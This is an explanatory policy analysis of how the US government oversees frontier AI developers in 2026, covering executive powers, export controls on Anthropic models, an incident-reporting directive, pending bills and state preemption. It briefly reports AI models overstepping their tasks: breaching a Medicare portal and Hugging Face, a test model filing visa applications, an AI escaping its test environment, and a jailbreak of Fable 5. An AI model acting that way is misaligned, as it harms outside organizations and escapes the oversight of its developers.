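Poor monitoring makes late detection more likely. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitors agents on its internal coding platform, but that models being evaluated run on a separate system that is not monitored by default. Sabin reports that OpenAI had also failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach. A company that detects incidents late could sincerely promise prompt disclosure and still leave a victim uninformed for months.

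The number of incidents a company reports is a poor guide to how safe it is. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. A company that never did such a review would have fewer incidents to disclose and could look safer. Comparing companies fairly would require knowing how many runs each one had checked and how likely its methods were to catch a model that had gone beyond its task.

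The security of model weights is even harder to assess from outside. If a company's model attacks another organization, the victim may notice, as Hugging Face did. But a spy who copies a company's weights leaves the originals in place and has good reason to keep the theft secret. The lack of a publicly known theft is therefore only weak evidence that companies have kept their promise to protect their weights. Stronger evidence would have to come from someone with access to the company's systems, such as an auditor who tried to access the weights and reported whether they succeeded.

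## What can a president do without Congress, and what needs a law?

A president can ask AI companies for more than they have promised, require more as a condition of doing business with the government, or use a power that Congress granted for another purpose. The Commerce Department took the last approach in June 2026, when it used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market within hours, although no federal law deals with withdrawing AI models. But a president acting alone cannot impose a general duty on all frontier developers, and a successor could quickly undo any duty the president did impose.

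### Persuasion

Officials don't need special legal power to ask a company for something. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects online banking and private messages. The agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

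*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency was alarmed because Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

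The two companies answered on December 5 in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They said they had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They did not announce a pause, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. VandeHei reports that it is unclear whether every company paused. The NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026).

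The companies therefore publicly accepted secrecy and better security, which also served their own interests, but not the request that would have taken time away from their research. Persuasion is fast, but when it happens in private, outsiders may not learn what officials asked for or whether they got it.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that government officials may try to persuade private parties but may not coerce them in order to suppress speech. Publishing mathematics is speech, so an agency could face a lawsuit if it threatened a company's contracts to keep a mathematics paper secret.

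### Testing contracts and purchasing terms

Congress has authorized NIST to do joint research with companies, so CAISI needs no new law to sign a testing agreement. In return for access, it can offer secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that a company could not get elsewhere.

Purchasing terms give officials more leverage, because the government can refuse to buy products that do not meet its conditions. A president could, for example, tell every agency to buy only models that CAISI has tested, as long as procurement law allows it. This would matter a lot to a company with large federal contracts but very little to one that sells mainly to consumers.

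The government can also label a supplier a security risk, as the Defense Department did to Anthropic in February 2026. Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access* traces the dispute to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In June, Anthropic was fighting the government in federal courts in Washington and California. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) calls the attempt to label Anthropic a risk legally dubious.

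In this case officials used the government's buying power to remove a company's restrictions on its models. An administration that wanted more safeguards could use purchasing terms to add them.

### Action against false promises

The Federal Trade Commission enforces a ban on deceptive business practices, which also covers AI companies. In 2024, for example, it acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000.

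Using the same law against a broken safety promise would be harder. The FTC would have to show that the statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. A company could be at risk if it wrote "outside experts test every model before release" and then skipped the tests. It would have a better defense if it had written "we intend to have outside experts test every model," because the FTC would have to show that it had not intended to.

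A company can also withdraw a promise to avoid misleading anyone in the future. Strict enforcement could lead companies to promise less, since a vague statement is safer than a precise one. For a first offense under this general ban, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop rather than a fine.

### Compulsory reporting under the Defense Production Act

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went beyond persuasion by relying on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law whose powers include demanding information from industry. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) defines these as broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could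 pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such risks are help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and models evading human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

Until Commerce set a better technical threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests. The order therefore made reporting mandatory on two subjects of the White House commitments, testing and weight security. But it did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model or to fix problems the tests found.

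Critics argued that Congress had written the act for defense production, not for routine oversight of commercial software. No court settled the question before Trump revoked the order.

### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Export control is the strongest tool a president has used on a frontier model so far. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals. It normally does so through public rules, but it can also send one company a private "is informed" letter that imposes the requirement immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

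The dispute with Anthropic began when a researcher at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, reported a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in Fable 5, the version for general customers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the government.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read certain code and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models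 could also find. It also said the US government was among those who had tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

Neither side published enough evidence to settle the dispute. If Anthropic is right, the government withdrew a model over an ability that competitors were still selling. If Sacks is right, Anthropic turned down a chance to avoid the controls.

Commerce's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, required a license for any foreign national to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. The export license requirement therefore cut off Americans too, although a developer that verified every customer's nationality could have kept serving them.

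R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That is a strong objection to controlling open models, which people can copy freely, but a weaker one here because both models ran on servers the company could shut off.

### Is using a model an export?

The legal problem is that Anthropic did not send its models anywhere. Customers send requests to a model running on servers the company controls, and they get answers without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce relied partly on the concept of a "deemed export". The law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

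But a "release" normally means revealing the technology itself. Commerce said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend those controls to remote access. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law might not cover remote access.

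The government has two plausible replies. The first is that access to a model allows distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The second is that a model's answers can be controlled technology, such as when they contain information needed to develop restricted hacking tools. Both replies would support blocking some answers or suspicious accounts, but they are a weak basis for stopping a Canadian customer from using a model to summarize a contract.

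Commerce also cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries, including China and Russia, although its letter covered foreign nationals from all countries. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked about this mismatch in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had skipped a required public notice process, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

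In May 2025, Trump's Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have put some model weights on the export control list. The rule would have given the administration a clearer legal basis for controlling those weights, but it would not have solved the main problem, because ordinary customers never receive the weights.

### The terms of Anthropic's return

After two weeks of talks, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations on June 26. About 100 organizations got access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The approval letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also cleared the foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic. Lutnick wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the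 two models.

He lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and address them
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet these commitments. The terms therefore covered models that did not yet exist, even though the dispute had been about a single jailbreak.

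No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued on June 23 to overturn the order but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce can use the same legal theory again, and the next company to receive a letter will know little more than Anthropic did about whether it could win in court.

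### When is an agreement voluntary?

Anthropic's June commitments were closer to the terms of a license than to voluntary pledges like the White House and Seoul commitments. No law required the company to make them, but it made them while the government was blocking its best products, and the government could block those products again if the company broke them. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the conditions as "the price of getting back online".

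Agreements with other companies are harder to classify. OpenAI accepted a limited first release of GPT-5.6 without any public order, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite what the company considered "optimal". VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's hidden role to a "secret regulatory regime".

Whether an agreement is voluntary depends on what a company would lose by refusing. A company that risks only criticism is free to refuse, but one whose main product officials might withdraw has a formal right to refuse and no real choice. Companies still have some power, though. In December, less than six months after the export controls ended, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly defended their cryptography research.

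A hidden threat can get companies to cooperate faster than a request alone. It also makes their cooperation poor evidence that voluntary policy works, because they may be responding to the threat. And it leaves companies unsure what they have to do to avoid government action, since Commerce never published a standard that Fable 5 had failed.

### The October directive on reporting incidents

The administration tried a different kind of pressure in October. On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them, and the model had not compromised any of the department's systems.

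The SI Force responded with a statement to Axios telling AI companies to disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

News reports differ on whether the Trump administration's AI incident reporting policy is binding. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) call it a "mandate" in their headline, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, summarizes their report as saying that the task force called reporting a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalties or means of enforcement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls it a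 "directive" and a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

The language sounded mandatory, but none of these reports identifies a law that backs it. The SI Force is a group of officials, and Congress has not given it power to make rules for companies. A legal duty to report would have to come from a statute, a rule or a contract, and would need to define an incident and set a deadline. For example, in a 2022 law on attacks against critical infrastructure, Congress told CISA to write rules that require companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours.

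Anthropic is a partial exception because it had promised in June to report malicious activity, but it could argue that a test model filling in visa forms was a malfunction, not malicious activity. For the other companies, the directive is best understood as a warning that officials who hear about an incident late may respond with the powers they do have, including contracts and export controls. That gives companies a reason to report incidents, but it doesn't specify which ones or how soon.

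### Courts, money and the next president

A president who goes beyond the powers that Congress and the Constitution provide can lose in court. In the classic example, President Truman seized steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. In 2024, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, which would make it harder for the Commerce Department to defend a broad meaning of "export".

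Courts may still be too slow to help. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, much less time than most lawsuits take. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from much of the usual judicial review, so a company would need narrower arguments, such as that Commerce had acted entirely outside the statute. Companies that need the government's goodwill may prefer not to sue.

Congress also controls the money, because the Constitution forbids spending that it has not approved. A president can assign existing staff to test AI models and could set up a task force by order in a week, but a large new agency with its own laboratories and inspectors would need funding from Congress.

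The 2023 order shows how easily a president can undo a predecessor's work. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, ending its instruction to collect reports from developers and the developers' duty to provide them. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finished it. Agencies had already worked on guidelines and testing for more than a year, and some of that work survived.

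### What only a statute can provide

A president can often get part of what a law would provide. The table shows the closest substitute for each measure and what it leaves out.

| Measure | What a president can do now | What a statute would add |
|---|---|---|
| General licensing | Require export licenses for some foreign access | Approval before any release, including to Americans |
| Compulsory access for testers | Sign agreements; set purchasing terms | A duty on every frontier developer |
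| New fines | Use penalties in existing laws | Fines for breaking AI safety duties |
| Liability | Support lawsuits under existing law | National rules on when developers must compensate victims |
| Preemption | Challenge state laws in court | Power to override state laws that are otherwise valid |
| Secure funding | Move staff and money within limits set by Congress | A dedicated budget and a testing body that a president cannot abolish |
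| Antitrust immunity | Decline to prosecute; use a narrow exception in the Defense Production Act | Broader protection, including from private lawsuits |

Companies could also gain from a licensing law, because a statute can limit the government's power as well as grant it. Congress could require officials to publish their criteria, show their evidence and allow an appeal. Anthropic's statement objected to losing Fable 5 but also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process. Rozenshtein also argues that Congress must set standards if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off.

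Antitrust law matters because some safety promises work only if competitors make them together. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

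To win under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, the subscribers must prove that the companies made an agreement and that it unreasonably restrained trade. Similar public statements do not prove an agreement, so proving one may be the weakest point in their case. But if the six companies that signed the White House accord also promised each other in writing to delay their next models by six months, there would be a written agreement, and customers could say it had denied them better products.

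A safety purpose might not protect such a promise from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous structures. Agreeing on a common way to test models is much less risky than agreeing when to release them, because each company can still compete on the product and its timing.

The president could tell the Justice Department not to bring an antitrust case, but customers could still sue for three times their losses. The Defense Production Act gives companies a legal defense if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors for national defense. Such an agreement comes with published rules and supervision by antitrust officials, which the one-page accord does not provide.

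Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work does not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for shared testing methods, but a joint pause would need stronger protection.

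### One rule in four forms

Suppose the government wants every frontier developer to give testers 30 days' access to a model before releasing it. One developer has a finished model but gives testers only ten days because a competitor is about to launch.

If the rule is a **pledge**, the company has broken its word, assuming it promised 30 days and didn't just say it intended to provide them. Reporters and customers can criticize the company if they find out. The FTC might act if the company also advertised the full 30 days to customers.

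Under a **contract**, the testing body can cite a signed term and end the cooperation. It could in theory sue, but it would struggle to put a price on 20 lost days of testing. If it ended the agreement, the government would lose access to the next model. A better contract would specify in advance what happens if the company releases early, though a company that is free to refuse might not sign it.

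An **executive order** can tell officials to have a team and secure computers ready for 30 days of testing. Order 14409 does roughly this, with 30 days as a maximum, but the company still has no duty to wait. The president could press companies to wait by telling agencies not to buy models that skipped the full period. Commerce could try to require an export license until the testing ended, but this would face the same legal doubts as in June, and a company that could identify its American users could still serve them without a license.

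A **statute** would require the company to wait. Congress would decide which models count, whether the 30 days run before public release or before the company's own staff start using the model, and what happens if testers find a danger on day 29. It would also have to set a penalty large enough to deter early release. If the model earns $10 million a day, releasing it 20 days early would bring in $200 million, and a $1 million fine would barely reduce the profit. A court order keeping the model off the market until testing ended would remove the incentive to release it early.

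## What would the bills before Congress add, and why have they not passed?

The main AI bills of 2026 would require frontier developers to hire outside auditors and report serious incidents, and some would let the government stop a model's release. None had become law by early December. These ideas have sponsors in both parties, but members disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws and which agency should be in charge. President Trump has argued that new rules are unnecessary.

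### Two House bills built around audits

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill on June 4, two days after Trump signed Order 14409. They wanted comments before introducing it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. Twice a year, an organization licensed by CAISI would check whether each developer was following its framework and whether its safeguards were adequate. The draft would also write CAISI into law and authorize $100 million a year for it through 2029. But the audit requirements would expire after three years,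 and the first audit would not be due until a year after the law passed, so companies would face only about two years of audits.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill on July 23, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill sorts companies into tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the one below it:

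- Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations publishes a report with each new model and tells the government about critical safety incidents.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, also publishes a safety framework, follows it and hires an outside auditor every year.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, also hires a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months on whether its safeguards are adequate.

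Most importantly for companies, breaking their own frameworks would become illegal, with fines of up to $1 million a day. A company could still loosen its framework and publish its reasons up to 30 days later, but it could not go below minimum requirements set by a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security.

The bill would also fix several weaknesses in the White House accord's audits. Auditors would get access to records, staff and systems, and the company would publish a redacted report within 30 days. The company would still choose and pay its auditor, but neither could have a financial stake in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result.

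Under the standard for the largest companies, a verifier would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company that expected its model to cure diseases could justify a larger chance of disaster. If the verifier recommended repairs, the bill itself would require the company only to describe what it had done or planned to do. Later regulations would determine when repairs were mandatory.

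Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, a developer might build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and have no duties under the bill.

#### What a 72-hour deadline would change

The June draft gave companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. The FRONTIER Act cuts this to 72 hours, starting when a company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. Such incidents include theft of model weights and loss of control of a model.

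OpenAI told Australia about its breach of the Medicare portal 29 days after its security team documented it. The bill would have given the company at most three days to report the breach if it counted as a loss of control, a term the bill does not define. But the report would have gone confidentially to the US Commerce Department, and the bill would not have required anyone to tell Australia.

Incident reporting has support beyond the bill's sponsors. In June another House Republican introduced a separate bill to require it, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, cited an AI system's escape from its developer's test environment that week. She said such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors", according to Rep. Trahan's office.

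### An emergency power with limits

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The June draft had no such emergency power.

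The secretary could issue a provisional order on preliminary evidence. It would last up to 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify it. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making new findings. Defying an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

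These rules would have given Anthropic more protection than it had under the export controls of June 2026. An emergency order would have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order. But courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional claims. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and a company in the same position could still lose a model for longer than that before a judge considered the case.

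The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the emergency process as the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit would also bind the president. An administration could try to avoid it by using export controls again and citing a different danger, such as a foreign rival copying the model.

The bill would not give government testers a right to examine models before release. The secretary would have to rely on voluntary testing, company reports and the licensed verifiers, who must report an imminent danger within 72 hours. Only the very large developers would have a verifier, so the government could learn of a danger at a smaller company too late to use its new power.

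### Senate plans for testing and blocking models

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, have been negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The senators had not published a text, so *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) takes the bill's terms from a Reuters report. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

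A duty of care can keep up with changing technology because it does not list the steps a company has to take. But a company may not know what counts as enough care until a regulator or court decides. Detailed duties like those in the FRONTIER Act are easier to follow but may become outdated.

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has focused on testing. His July bill would make developers give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A company that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. The NSA could examine a model much more closely with the weights than by sending it questions, but spies would also have another place to try to steal them from.

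The bill text from Senator Warner's office (2026) covers models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could modify to do so. This definition would include a dangerous model that took little computing power to train. But a developer might not know whether the law applied until it had tested the finished model, whereas it could check a computing-power threshold during training by counting operations.

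Warner's later bill would create an AI Safety Board and provide for access to models 45 days before release. Order 14409 asks companies for at most 30 days of access before release, and they can refuse.

The table compares the accord with the two House texts and the Senate negotiators' plan.

| | Accord | June House draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate negotiators' plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Six signatories | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $50 million in revenue; most duties start at $500 million | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; more duties for larger companies | Developers of the most advanced models |
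| Testing | Company monitors its own models | Company tests under its published framework | Same | Disputed |
| Audits | Outside auditor; no set frequency | Licensed verifier twice a year | Yearly audit; verifier's report every six months for the largest | Not published |
| Incident reports | None required | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Not published |
| Power to stop a release | None | No emergency power | Emergency orders from the commerce secretary | Yes, with a challenge in court |
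| Penalties | None | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Not published |
| Effect on state law | None | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Overrides rules on three subjects, with no end date | Overrides state AI laws |

### September 29, 2026

On the day Trump and six companies signed the accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass the AI Safety Board bill (the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act) by unanimous consent. This procedure skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

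Warner had little time because he expected Congress to stay away from Washington until after the November 3 midterm elections. He said two days later that he would keep pushing the bill.

Cruz had a competing bill under negotiation. He chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees the department that houses CAISI. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published that morning, quotes him as saying "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". He said he was frustrated and wanted to move forward, but any markup, where a committee amends and votes on a bill, would have to wait until after the election. If Warner had succeeded, the Senate would have passed a different plan without Cruz's committee shaping it.

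A single senator can block a bill from passing by unanimous consent, so the objection is little evidence of how many senators supported Warner's bill. To pass it over the objection, Thune would normally have had to schedule debate, and Warner would have needed 60 votes to end that debate.

### What stands in the way

#### Preemption

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have stopped states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. The stated reason was the need for "uniform Federal oversight". A company that sells one model nationwide has good reason to want one set of rules, especially as more states legislate. Illinois had passed its own frontier model bill shortly before the draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

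Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states.

The FRONTIER Act is narrower and would override state rules for developers only on outside audits, incident reports and the disclosure of catastrophic risks. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, welcomed the change and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far, according to Capitol Releases.

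But the FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption has no end date, while the June draft's would have ended after three years. The Act's preemption would also start as soon as the bill became law, although large developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. Companies could therefore be free of some state duties before the federal ones began.

The wording could also be disputed in court. The bill would bar states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and California could argue that its existing law is not new. Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, but a court would start with the text of the statute.

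Two House plans from November would leave stronger state laws in force, just as states can now set a minimum wage above the federal one. This would remove the safety groups' main objection, but companies would not get the single national standard that makes a federal law attractive to many of them.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have preempted state laws without setting a federal standard. Later proposals have therefore offered federal duties in exchange for preemption, and much of the argument is about whether those duties are strong enough. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak.

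#### White House opposition

In mid-September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the government already had tremendous power over AI companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves and warned that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its lead over China.

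Johnson's warning does not apply to most of these bills, because none of the main ones would impose a general moratorium. But his view matters because the Speaker largely controls which bills reach a House vote. A president's opposition also makes lawmakers in his party less willing to support a bill.

Trump has another reason to dislike the FRONTIER Act. Its emergency process would limit his freedom to act against a model by setting deadlines and requiring written findings and reports to Congress.

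#### Which committee and which agency

After the FRONTIER Act was introduced, the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee because it falls partly within the jurisdiction of both. Each chair can delay a bill, and each committee tends to favor the agencies it oversees.

Members have proposed four different agencies:

- Obernolte and Trahan chose the Commerce Department. Trahan told an audience in September that this would keep AI safety "out in the open", not "buried inside the national security apparatus".
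- Warner's July bill would send models to the NSA, which can compare a model's hacking skills with secret knowledge of real attacks.
- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department test advanced models, including for loss of control.
- Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

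The Senate negotiators also disagreed over who should run the tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. To resolve the disagreement, Congress could have the Commerce Department run a public process and call on the NSA and the Energy Department for secret tests, much as CAISI already does by agreement. Congress would still have to decide who had the final word when the agencies disagreed.

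#### Industry lobbying

According to Stan, a lobbyist took part in the Senate negotiators' talks and was one of Reuters' four sources on their terms. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, rejected Trump's description of AI fears as a "hoax", but he wanted industry to design its own rules first and Congress to write some of them into law later.

Safety groups lobby too. Carson's group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Lobbying is clearly part of the debate, but it is hard to show that it stopped any particular bill, because the disputes over preemption and agencies would exist without it.

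#### Floor time

Thune said in September that he thought his bill with Klobuchar took the right approach but did not know whether it would gain traction. His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect AI legislation to get a vote, citing the short schedule and other priorities. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on the day of those comments, several of them told Roll Call.

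The schedule only partly explains the delay. Stan reports that Cruz canceled a markup before the August recess so his committee could focus on child safety. Leaders can also find time for a bill they consider urgent, but they are reluctant to spend days debating one that may not have 60 votes. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that by September 11, senators were again arguing over how far the bill should go.

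### December 2026 and the new Congress

Congress can still act in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new year. Leaders sometimes attach a smaller bill to a large spending or defense bill that has to pass. A bill with new duties, a new agency official and preemption would be hard to attach, because opponents of any part could threaten to hold up the whole package.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then expires. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number and has to go through committee again. New negotiations could build on the FRONTIER Act, which already has detailed wording and sponsors from both parties.

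The midterms determined which party controls each chamber from January. The majority picks the committee chairs and decides which bills get a vote, so a change of control can revive a bill that the previous leaders ignored. A change of control also affects oversight. Even if Congress passed no new law, a committee could subpoena the audit reports that the accord allows companies to keep private.

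Whatever the balance of seats, neither party will have the 60 senators usually needed to end debate or the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a veto. Trump stays in office until January 2029, so a frontier AI law before then will almost certainly need votes from both parties and either his signature or many Republican votes to override his veto.

Even a quick agreement would take time to produce results. If Trump signed the FRONTIER Act on July 1, 2027, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders immediately. The new under secretary would have until late December to set minimum standards for safety frameworks, and large developers would have until July 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire an auditor. If the first verifier got its license in March 2028, the largest companies would not have to hire a verifier until March 2029.

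## How do other governments combine promises with law?

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws governing frontier developers, but Congress has not. All three laws build on the voluntary safety frameworks that companies began publishing in 2023. Each company still writes its own plan for managing its models' risks, but a regulator or prosecutor can now enforce that plan. Britain still tests models by agreement with developers, although its government promised in 2024 to legislate.

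| | European Union | California | New York | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | AI Act, with a voluntary code | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Testing agreements |
| Models covered | Generally above 10²⁵ computing operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Those that companies offer |
| Deadline for incident reports | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | None |
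| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| Enforceable from | August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | – |

### Europe's code under a binding law

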